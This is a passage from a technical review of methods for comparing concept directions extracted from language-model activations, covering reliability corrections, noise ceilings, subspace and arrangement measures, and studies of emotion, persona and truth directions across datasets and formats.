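| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This derivation requires a reference direction close to Fisher's discriminant, and a well-trained logistic probe is usually close enough. A difference in means does not satisfy $\Sigma w = \delta$ unless the activations vary equally in every direction, so it can share irrelevant variation, such as sentence length, with the probe under test. With difference-in-means references, $R^2$ on the truthfulness data fell from 0.98 to 0.79. This limit matters because much of the work on concept directions uses the difference in means. Replacing the total covariance with the within-class covariance also lowered $R^2$, to 0.83.

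The relation also depends on how well the classes in the target dataset can be separated. A probe with an AUROC of 0.76 has a Mahalanobis cosine with the best direction of 0.45 if the classes lie very far apart, 0.63 if the best possible SNR is 2, and 1 if no direction has a higher AUROC. Datasets with small and differing separations therefore fall on different lines. In synthetic data with a maximum SNR between 0.1 and 2, the relation was nearly linear within each group, but a single line through all the groups had an $R^2$ of only 0.67. Class imbalance has a similar effect because it changes the factor of $\tfrac14$ in the total covariance. In simulations where the rarer class made up between 0.4% and 50% of the examples, $R^2$ was 0.84.

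Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte argue that small separation isn't a problem in their language-model data, because the maximum SNR exceeded 20 in every dataset. That figure probably overstates the separation on new examples, because they computed it on training halves of at most about 2,000 examples in thousands of dimensions, where some direction can separate almost any labelling perfectly. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, but an AUROC of 0.95 requires an SNR of only 2.3. Still, the theory doesn't need an SNR of 20, since the slope is only 7% below its limiting value at a maximum SNR of 5.

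Using the Mahalanobis cosine to predict transfer doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because training the reference probe takes labelled examples from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. But estimating the covariance takes no labels, so a researcher who already has two directions can compare their scores on any collection of texts.

### Other ways to weight the dimensions

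The ordinary cosine between two probes depends on how we choose to weight the axes of activation space. If we stretch the space along one axis and adjust the probe weights to compensate, every text keeps its score, but the ordinary cosine changes. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening, a transformation that makes activations vary equally in all directions, as one way to make this choice. The Mahalanobis cosine does not change under this stretching, because it depends only on the probes' scores.

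A "whitened cosine" can mean two different things. Whitening activations divides them by their spread, so the cosine between two whitened differences in means is weighted by the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which amplifies the dimensions that vary least. Comparing directions by the scores they give weights by $\Sigma$ instead, which suppresses those dimensions. For example, if the activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05 along two uncorrelated coordinates, and two datasets give the differences in means (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the ordinary cosine is 0.98. Weighting by $\Sigma$ gives 1.00, because the two vectors score texts almost identically. Weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives −0.60, because the concept moves the second coordinate up by two standard deviations in one dataset and down by two in the other. This is also the $\Sigma$-weighted cosine between the Fisher discriminants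 that the two datasets would yield. $\Sigma$ is therefore the right weighting for comparing two vectors as detectors, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the right one for checking whether the two datasets yield the same optimal detector.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another weighting, the causal inner product, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). It uses the covariance of the vectors that represent the tokens in the model's vocabulary. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the length of an activation vector under this weighting is the root-mean-square of its dot products with the centred token vectors. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector, so adding a vector to the final activation changes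 the scores. The cosine between two vectors under this weighting is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that each would produce.

The causal inner product uses one matrix per model, whereas the Mahalanobis cosine needs one per dataset. The causal inner product measures whether two vectors would promote the same words, so it is more relevant to steering than to detection. But most researchers steer at middle layers, and later layers can transform a vector before it is mapped to the vocabulary. A high causal cosine at a middle layer therefore only suggests that the two vectors promote the same words.

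### Reliability

None of these weightings separates a real difference from noise. For that, we need the reliability $r$ of each extraction, which is the expected cosine between two vectors extracted from independent samples of the same kind and size. With a single stimulus set, a researcher can split the set randomly in half several times and compute $h$, the average cosine between the vectors extracted from the two halves. Each half has only half the data, so $h$ understates $r$. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this, giving the estimate $r \approx 2h/(1+h)$.

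The correction raises the split-half cosines for Said and colleagues' sentiment directions from 0.74–0.87 to 0.85–0.93 in English and from 0.10–0.40 to 0.18–0.57 in Yoruba. They kept each topic within one half, because topics shared across the halves would have inflated the agreement between them.

The largest test of reliability comes from Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 stories for each side. They then took differences in means in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The medians below are ranges over the three models:

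| Stories per side | Cosine between independent extractions | AUROC on held-out stories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |

Vectors extracted from 8 stories classified well, even though two independent extractions were more than 60 degrees apart. Agreement improved with more stories by the amount expected from sampling noise. Under the rule for added data in the previous section, cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 at 8 stories should rise to 0.91 to 0.93 at 128.

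The correction from half to full data works here too. Agreement between vectors from separate quarters of the stories was 0.988 to 0.990. From this, the formula predicts agreement of 0.994 to 0.995 between halves, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found.

Some concepts need far more examples than others, so a sample size that suits one may not suit another. The vectors for truthfulness versus lying and for loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in all three models. Pairs whose two sides used similar words generally took longer, perhaps because the extraction had fewer simple vocabulary differences to use.

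### The noise ceiling

Suppose two stimulus sets, A and B, have the true differences in means $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. If the extractions share no examples, noise leaves their average dot product unchanged but lengthens the estimates by factors of $1/\sqrt{r_A}$ and $1/\sqrt{r_B}$. The expected cosine is therefore about

$$\cos(\delta_A, \delta_B)\,\sqrt{r_A r_B}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$ is the noise ceiling, the cosine we would expect if the true directions were identical. Dividing the observed cosine by this ceiling gives an estimate of the cosine between the true directions. For example, if the observed cosine is 0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the ceiling is 0.67 and the corrected cosine is 0.60. Noise accounts for some of the disagreement, but the true directions still appear to be about 53 degrees apart.

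When the ceiling is close to 1, noise explains very little of the disagreement between two directions. Scherbakov and colleagues used two models to write their stories, and the directions from the two writers' stories had a median cosine of about 0.87. With 500 stories per side from each writer, noise alone should have left the cosine at about 0.99. That figure came from random halves that each contained stories by both writers, so it reflects the effect of drawing different stories but not the effect of changing the writer. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to how much irrelevant context changes a model's answers to each question in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two halves of one model's trials correlated at 0.73 on average, while the correlations between different models were near zero, so noise could not have hidden a strong common pattern.

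The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. The Yoruba direction in Gemma 4 E2B has a split-half cosine of 0.10, and hence a full-data reliability of 0.18. If two extractions were both this noisy, an observed cosine of 0.15 between them would be corrected to 0.82. If their split-half cosine were really 0.05, the corrected value would be 1.6, which is impossible for a cosine. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* therefore always reports the corrected value beside the raw one and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed. Examples shared between the extractions also inflate the corrected value, since they raise the observed cosine but not the reliabilities used to correct it.

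*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the agreement between two directions, for false negatives and false positives in a model's judgments of clinical risk, with a ceiling from split halves of the patients. It also subtracts one direction from the other and tests whether the remainder ranks conditions in patients held out of the extraction. If the two directions differ only by noise, the shared signal cancels and the AUROC should be close to 0.5. An AUROC well above that would mean the difference contains information. The test assumes that both directions are about equally reliable. If one is noisier, scaling both to unit length leaves it with less of the shared signal, and some of that signal survives the subtraction.

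### Why bootstrap agreement looks too high

Many studies assess stability without using independent samples. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral themes, such as care and fairness, in a small model, OLMo-2 1B. Each probe used 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. To test a probe's stability, Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs with replacement from the same 32, retrained the probe and measured its cosine with the original, repeating this 200 times. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and above 0.80 from the middle layers on. Reblitz-Richardson considers a direction stable when the cosine is above 0.8.

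That threshold is lower than it looks. A vector from a resample contains all the noise of the original plus about as much again. For a difference in means, the expected cosine between the two is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2-r}},$$

so a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.44. Pure noise, with $r = 0$, would give 0.71. The paper uses trained probes, for which the formula is only a rough guide, but its early-layer directions may be barely reproducible.

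The noise also affects the paper's main result, an average cosine of about 0.26 between the six moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concluded from this that the model represents the themes as distinct but overlapping. The overlap is unlikely to be noise, because each probe used different sentences and unrelated errors would give a cosine near 0. But if the reliability is 0.44, the corrected cosine is about 0.6, and the themes would be much closer together than the uncorrected value indicates, though still distinct.

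*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has a milder version of the problem. It compares vectors from smaller samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs, but the smaller samples come from those same 500 pairs, so the cosines overstate how closely separate samples would agree. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and the paper concludes that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable vector. For a difference in means, cosines of 0.9 and 0.95 here correspond to about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100 pairs and 0.86 between two separate samples of 150.

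### Comparing sets of directions

If each extraction returns several directions for one concept, we can compare the subspaces they span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$.

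In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap between two subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of their principal angles, which gives 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compared the ten leading dimensions of the activations for three concepts in three models. The overlap was about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 between political leaning and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by only 0.002, but this baseline is too low for real activations. Unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation, it tends to take up one of the ten dimensions for every concept, which alone can raise the overlap by as much as 0.1.

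This kind of average also doesn't show how the subspaces overlap. A value of 0.2 could mean that two of ten dimensions coincide and the rest are perpendicular, or that all ten angles are about 63 degrees. A high overlap doesn't mean that the concept directions align, since two perpendicular vectors can lie in the same plane. The choice of texts also matters. In the Gemma models, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the ten leading dimensions of positive and negative texts together contained at least 95% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, while the ten leading dimensions of either kind alone contained about 10%.

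If each extraction covers many concepts, representational similarity analysis compares how the concepts are arranged. The researcher computes the cosine between every pair of concepts in one extraction, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. This works even between models whose activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses this method to compare truth directions for 33 kinds of fact, such as citizenship or official language, across 14 small models. After correction for reliability, the agreement averaged 0.80 over the 91 pairs of models.

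The same paper shows that the arrangement can stay similar while the directions change. Adding a full stop to every sentence changed the overall truth direction so much that the old and new versions had a cosine of only 0.474, but the arrangements of the directions for separate kinds of fact still correlated at 0.775. This is possible because rotating every direction in a set in the same way leaves the cosines within the set unchanged, even if no direction lines up with its counterpart. Two extractions could even place their concepts in entirely separate dimensions and still have exactly the same arrangement.

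Centred kernel alignment has the same blind spot. Stack the directions from the two extractions as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, in the same order, and subtract the average row from each. Linear centred kernel alignment is

$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It depends only on the dot products within each set, so rotating either set changes nothing. It can also be high when there is no relation at all. Ten random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and so are ten others. Centred kernel alignment between the two sets exceeds 0.99, although no vector resembles its counterpart. Representational similarity analysis avoids this particular error if it leaves out each concept's cosine with itself.

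Noise and arbitrary signs can also make a comparison of arrangements unreliable. In OLMo-2 1B, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found a reliability of 0.59 across all kinds of fact, but 0.91 across the 13 on which the truth direction worked reasonably well. In an earlier analysis of a Qwen model, three of six resamples produced arrangements that correlated negatively with the original, because the signs of two or three directions had flipped.

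### A procedure for comparing two extractions

1. Use the same model, layer, token position and estimator for both stimulus sets. Fix the sign of each direction with labelled examples.

2. Split each set in half by topic or source, average the cosine over many splits and apply $2r/(1+r)$. If the reliability is low, collect more examples before comparing anything.

3. Compute the ordinary cosine between the full extractions, with no examples in common. Compare it with the ceiling $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$ and with the cosines obtained after shuffling the labels. Report the raw and corrected values together.

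4. Choose the texts on which agreement matters, preferably including some from neither stimulus set. On these, compute the Mahalanobis cosine with the total covariance, along with the AUROC of each direction.

5. If the cosine falls clearly below the ceiling, test whether the difference between the directions classifies held-out examples. This can reveal a real difference that is too small to affect the AUROC of either direction.

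6. For several concepts, report the cosine between each direction and its counterpart before any measure of subspaces or arrangements.

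## Experiments that change only the stimulus set

The simplest way to find out how much a direction depends on its examples is to change only the examples and keep the model, layer and estimator fixed. Researchers tried this on image classifiers before language models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs by scene, such as bedroom or cornfield. They extracted vectors for 32 visual concepts from each of two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and the two for rocks had a cosine similarity of −0.02.

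Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the two collections differ too much in content. For example, about 12% of the Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. They also named individual neurons after the concepts that activate them, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different names from the two collections. One neuron was named for pool tables using ADE20k but for horses using Pascal. Without repeated extractions from a single collection, the comparison can't separate the effect of content from sampling noise. The vectors were also classifier weights, which tend to be less reproducible than differences in means.

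### Seven prompt formats for 36 behaviours

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (written in 2025, posted in February 2026), makes noise easier to rule out. It covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model, with 1,000 two-choice questions for each. One set tests for short-sightedness, for instance by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

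Braun created the contrast between positive and negative examples in three ways: by appending an answer to the question, by putting an instruction before it, or by putting five worked examples before it. Using one, two or all three of these gives seven formats. For each format and behaviour, Braun took the difference in means over 250 pairs at layer 13, then steered the model with it on 500 new questions. The cosines between formats for the same behaviour were:

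| Formats compared | Token where the activation is read | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both with an appended answer | The answer, in both | 0.25–0.86 |
| Both with an appended answer and with an instruction, worked examples or both | The answer, in both | 0.61–0.86 |
| Both without an appended answer | The end of the prompt, in both | 0.32–0.44 |
| One with an appended answer, one without | Different tokens | As low as 0.07 |

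Sampling noise explains very little of this. In the two formats that have an instruction but no appended answer, vectors from ten pairs had an average cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs, for most behaviours. For a difference in means, this implies a cosine above 0.99 between independent sets of 250 pairs. Yet the cosine between the two formats' vectors was at most 0.44, even though Braun read both at the same layer and token position. The plain format, which has only an appended answer, is noisier, but its reliability at 250 pairs is still about 0.9 for most behaviours. At that reliability, noise alone would lower its cosine with either instruction format only to about 0.95.

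Token position accounts for part of the differences. A model about to choose an answer has to do something different from a model that has just read one, and every cosine below 0.25 came from a comparison across these two positions. But position can't explain the cosines of 0.32 to 0.44, because the formats compared there share the same position.

The instruction vectors were stable when Braun drew new questions for each subset, but the instructions written for each behaviour stayed the same. Anything peculiar to the instructions' wording is therefore present in every subset, and resampling the questions can't average it out.

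Braun measured how far each steering vector shifted the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers towards the behaviour. All seven formats had a positive average effect, and none was consistently the best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others. For many pairs of formats, the two sets of effects had a correlation above 0.8 across the 36 behaviours.

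For individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed. The vectors from worked examples alone had negative correlations with many of the others, so they tended to work on different questions. Depending on the format, 29% to 43% of the questions moved away from the behaviour. If two vectors each independently moved a third of the questions the wrong way, they would push 44% of the questions in opposite directions and could still have the same average effect.

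Braun concludes that the formats give different linear approximations of the same nonlinear representation, and that steering depends mainly on the behaviour and much less on the prompt. The correlations across behaviours support the claim about steering, but they are weaker evidence for a common representation, because the test questions for some behaviours may be easier to shift with any vector that promotes the right answer. Negative correlations across questions are also hard to reconcile with the vectors approximating the same representation.

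The comparison between formats has two other weaknesses. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so a difference in effect may reflect length as well as direction. Braun also tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, and notes that this may favour vectors extracted from the plain format.

### One persona in three kinds of text

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) changed the kind of text instead of the parts of a prompt. The paper extracted a persona vector (a direction for a character trait) for "evil", meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate people. It used OLMo-3-7B before any training as an assistant, so the model could only continue a text. In the description format, the prompt described a malicious or kind man called Alex, and the model continued a sentence about what he would do. In the dialogue format, the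 model wrote Alex's next line in a conversation, and in the narration format, it continued a story.

All three pairwise cosines were below 0.5. Token position can't explain this in the way it does for Braun's formats, because the team averaged the activations over all the generated tokens each time. They also scaled every vector to the same length before steering, which rules out vector length as a cause of any differences in steering effects.

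The three vectors worked about equally well. On a scale from 0 to 100, the unsteered model's continuations scored 1.6 for evil. Averaged over tests in all three formats, the description vector added 12.8 points, the narration vector 12.2 and the dialogue vector 9.9. In dialogues, the narration vector added more than the dialogue vector did (25.5 points versus 18.8), but scores varied so much between answers that this gap may be due to chance. Of the nine combinations of extraction and test format, only the dialogue vector tested on narration had no statistically significant effect.

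Noise is harder to rule out here than in Braun's experiment. Before the vectors were extracted, a second language model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended character. The share of pairs that passed was 72% for description, 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue. If each format started with about 100 pairs, as in the team's standard procedure, the dialogue vector came from about 14. At that sample size, the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted from stories would have a reliability of 0.5 to 0.6. If the same held here, the noise ceiling between dialogue and description would be about 0.7, and a measured cosine just under 0.5 would correspond to a true cosine of almost 0.7.

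Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with a different judge. The cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.99 for description, 0.98 for narration and 0.93 for dialogue, while cosines between formats stayed between 0.43 and 0.48. The choice of judge therefore matters very little. But the two judges probably kept many of the same continuations, so these figures overstate how well independent extractions would agree.

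The vectors might differ because each format brings out a different kind of evil. The team had a model sort the steered outputs into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks by someone who feels challenged, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. The description vector produced more attacks by people who felt challenged, and the dialogue vector produced more idealism and hardly any cruelty for pleasure. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the cosines were again below 0.5, but the dialogue vector produced more cruelty for pleasure, so the link between a format and a kind of evil did not replicate.

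### Emotions in stories, faces and voices

The largest change of examples is from text to images. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three models that read both text and images. They used three sets of stories, each by a different language model, and four image collections: two of real faces, one of computer-generated portraits and one of computer-generated scenes. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average over the six emotions and removed the main directions of variation in neutral examples.

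Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31, but adding either kind could change which emotion the model attributed to a face. In Qwen3-VL, adding an image-derived vector raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered those of the other five by an average of 1.43. Text-derived vectors had similar effects. The steering was fairly specific to emotion, changing the model's answer about emotion for 47% of faces and its answer about gender for only 2%.

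Xing and colleagues then tested whether the emotions have similar relations to one another in text and images. They found the rotation that best aligned five of the text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, this raised the sixth emotion's cosine to between 0.29 and 0.53, higher than with shuffled labels. Since a rotation fitted to five emotions also improved the match for the sixth, part of the difference between text and image vectors must be shared across emotions rather than due to unrelated errors in each vector.

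The exception was RAF-DB, one of the two collections of real faces. After the rotation, the cosines between its vectors and the text vectors were only 0.08 to 0.21. Its emotions were also arranged differently from those in AffectNet, the other collection of real faces. In RAF-DB, disgust lay closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas in AffectNet, disgust lay closer to anger and fear closer to surprise. Both collections contain photographs with the same six labels, so neither the medium nor the choice of tokens can explain this difference. They may apply the labels differently, or contain different kinds of expression under the same label.

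Changing the source altered the arrangement of the emotions more than changing the model did. In the representational similarity analysis, the median correlation between arrangements was 0.95 for the same source in two models and 0.66 for two sources in the same model.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Pulak Kuli compared emotion directions from different groups of speakers in the speech model Moshi. Kuli extracted each direction by subtracting the average activation on neutral recordings from the average on recordings of that emotion. The anger directions from two groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, which is well above any that Xing and colleagues found between text and images, but only slightly above the 0.60 between anger and surprise.

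For sadness, however, the cosine between the two directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and any other emotion. Sadness was also the only emotion that Kuli could steer reliably. An emotion classifier gave the steered speech an average probability of 0.65 for sadness, more than the 0.45 it gave real sad recordings. It gave speech steered towards anger an average probability of only 0.18 for anger, compared with 0.33 for happiness.

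### What separates high agreement from low agreement

Some changes of examples hardly seem to affect the direction. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used synthetic sentences, which a model had rewritten to express different emotions, and eight collections of human writing that included Reddit comments, German plays and Hindi stories. For each emotion, they compared the average activation in each collection with the average for the synthetic sentences. The mean cosine similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and language.

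These cosines are less impressive than they look because most activations in a layer share a large common component, and the paper's main text doesn't state whether the team removed it first. Suppose the average activation for an emotion is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an emotion-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The averages from two collections would then have a cosine of 0.9 even if their emotion-specific vectors were perpendicular. Reichman and colleagues also trained probes in the space they had derived from the synthetic sentences. These probes identified the emotion in human writing only 39% to 47% of the time, which is better than chance but much weaker than a cosine of 0.9 might suggest.

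The studies subtract different baselines, which makes their cosines hard to compare:

| Study | What changed | What was subtracted | Cosine for the same concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Prompt format | Examples of the opposite behaviour | 0.07–0.86 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Description, dialogue or story | Examples of the opposite character | Below 0.5 |
| Xing and colleagues | Stories or images | Average of six emotions, plus neutral variation | 0.15–0.31 |
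| Kuli | Speakers | Neutral speech | 0.65 for anger, 0.60 for happiness |
| Reichman and colleagues | Synthetic or human writing | Not stated | 0.83–0.94 |

Subtracting neutral speech leaves whatever emotional speech has in common, such as greater energy, in every emotion's direction, while subtracting the average emotion removes it. We can estimate the effect by assuming that anger and surprise share one component, identical in both groups of speakers, that accounts for the whole cosine of 0.60. This component would make up 60% of each vector's squared length, leaving 40% to produce the extra 0.05. The anger-specific parts from the two groups would then have a cosine of only 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13.

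After the average emotion is subtracted, the six vectors from each source in Xing and colleagues' study sum to roughly zero. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between different emotions across two sources must be −1/5 of the average for matching emotions. Cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 for matching emotions therefore imply an average of about −0.03 to −0.06 for mismatched ones. Even a matching cosine of 0.2 is well above that level, whereas Kuli's 0.65 for anger barely exceeds the cosine with surprise.

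Format seems to matter more than content, as long as the baseline stays the same. Al Zami and colleagues got a cosine of 0.99 when they rebuilt a direction from new questions of the same kind, and Scherbakov and colleagues got about 0.87 when a different model wrote the stories. Cosines fell below 0.5 when Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved from description to dialogue, and to between 0.32 and 0.44 when Braun changed what came before the question. This is probably because a typical stimulus set contains hundreds of different questions or topics but only one format, so averaging removes most of the effect of individual questions but leaves the effect of the format intact.

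Token position can have a large effect even when the text hardly changes. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, adding a full stop lowered the cosine between truth directions to 0.474, but it also made the last token a punctuation mark instead of a word. Braun's lowest cosines also came from a change of position.

A broad concept might also give less consistent directions, because each stimulus set can sample a different part of it. There is less evidence for this, but in Braun's data some behaviours are less uniform than others, even within one format. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the difference vector for a single pair was typically about twice as long as the mean of all the difference vectors. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long, because vectors in conflicting directions partly cancel in the mean. If the difference vectors have similar lengths, those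 of two pairs about the same behaviour have an expected cosine of about $1/2^2 = 0.25$ in the easiest cases and less than $1/4^2 \approx 0.06$ in the hardest.

That variation may reflect the concept's breadth or questions that capture the behaviour badly. Averaging over 250 pairs removes most of it, so it doesn't by itself make two large stimulus sets yield different directions. Breadth would lower the cosine between the two directions only if the sets covered different parts of the concept.

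### Whether the shared part is the concept

Replacing the examples shows what two directions share, but the shared part may not be the concept. Kuli tested this by removing the component that the four emotion directions shared most strongly. If it were irrelevant to anger, removing it should have improved the anger direction. Removing half of it did raise the classifier's average probability for anger from 0.18 to 0.29 and lower its probability for happiness from 0.33 to 0.16, but removing all of it reduced the probability for anger to 0.02. For surprise, removing even half made steering worse. The shared component isn't specific to any one emotion, but making the model sound angry seems to require some of it.

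Moshi's activations contained the information needed to tell the emotions apart. At layer 24, a probe distinguished anger, happiness and surprise in new speakers 68% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The differences from neutral speech contained little of this information because they consisted mostly of what the three emotions share.

Xing and colleagues have better evidence that a shared part can matter for a specific concept. They aligned the three models, averaged each emotion's vectors over all the models and sources, and took the subspace spanned by the differences between these averages. The original vectors had an average cosine of about 0.6 with their projections onto this subspace, so about 36% of their squared length lay inside it. They then steered Qwen3-VL with each part separately. The part inside the subspace raised the matching emotion slightly more than the original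 vector did. The part outside, which held most of the squared length, had almost no effect.

The team needed steering to establish this, because the cosines alone could not show which part of a vector changes the model's answers. It also needed several emotions from every source, so that it could subtract what the emotions have in common and check that steering raised one emotion and lowered the others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the format for only one trait, evil, so whatever their three evil vectors share could represent evil, any strongly marked character, or unpleasant events in general.

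Even using several concepts and sources can't rule out a feature that always accompanies one of the concepts. In all three of Xing and colleagues' story collections, language models wrote about the same six assigned emotions. If nearly every angry story describes an injustice, the anger direction the collections share may partly represent injustice.

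## Whether truth and deception directions transfer between datasets

Research on truth and deception relies more on transfer, meaning how well a direction learned from one dataset works on another, than on the cosine between two directions. Researchers usually train a probe on each dataset, test it on all of them and present the AUROCs in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal cells show how well each probe classifies new examples from its own dataset, and the off-diagonal cells show transfer.

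An off-diagonal cell is hard to interpret without the diagonal cell in the same column. An AUROC of 0.6 is poor if a probe trained on the test dataset reaches 0.99, but close to the best possible if that probe reaches only 0.62. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the two datasets share a signal, but its relation to the labels is reversed. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the classes as well as one with 0.8 but ranks them in the opposite order.

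Probes can transfer well between datasets even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of truth datasets. Yet a probe trained on definitions ("A triangle has three sides") had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while a probe trained on sycophantic answers had only 0.60 on definitions. The Mahalanobis cosine, unlike the ordinary one, distinguishes these cases. When the ordinary cosine is low, good transfer suggests that both datasets contain a signal that either probe can detect, while chance-level transfer suggests that the probes rely on different signals. Even with chance-level transfer, the datasets may share a signal that a probe missed because its training data contained one that was easier to learn.

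### The case for a general truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that directions from simple true and false statements worked on other topics and sentence structures. They also intervened along these directions to change the model's answers. However, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a related kind of probe lost roughly 20% in accuracy when the statements contained negations.

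Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that such failures come mainly from the models and not from the probes. They trained four kinds of classifier on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5:

| Model | Successful topics |
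|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

This is a lenient standard, since an AUROC of 0.55 would pass, so the trend across models is more convincing than any single count. The choice of layer may also have weakened the smaller models' results. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which tracks truth with or without negation, with one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A later layer might have given the 8B model a better result. But this probably doesn't explain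 the whole trend, because the 70B models were tested at layer 33 of 80, which is only slightly deeper in proportion.

Using Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues then trained probes on all the simple statements together and tested them on harder material. The probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia questions, and on questions about a supplied passage. The probes also worked on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The team paired each MMLU question with one correct and one incorrect answer, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising difficult questions. Putting incorrect worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

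The probes trained on simple statements even did better on MMLU than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU examples. This may be because an 8B model doesn't know many of the answers, so the official labels often disagree with what the model represents as true. Simple facts give cleaner labels. This transfer from easy facts to exam questions in a different format is some of the best evidence for a general truth direction.

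### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A second language model graded the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic probe on the activation at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

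Probes for general-knowledge questions transferred well to one another, and the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Most other pairs had cosine similarities below 0.5 and transferred badly. The biology and mathematics datasets were the most isolated. The results were similar in two other models and at an earlier layer.

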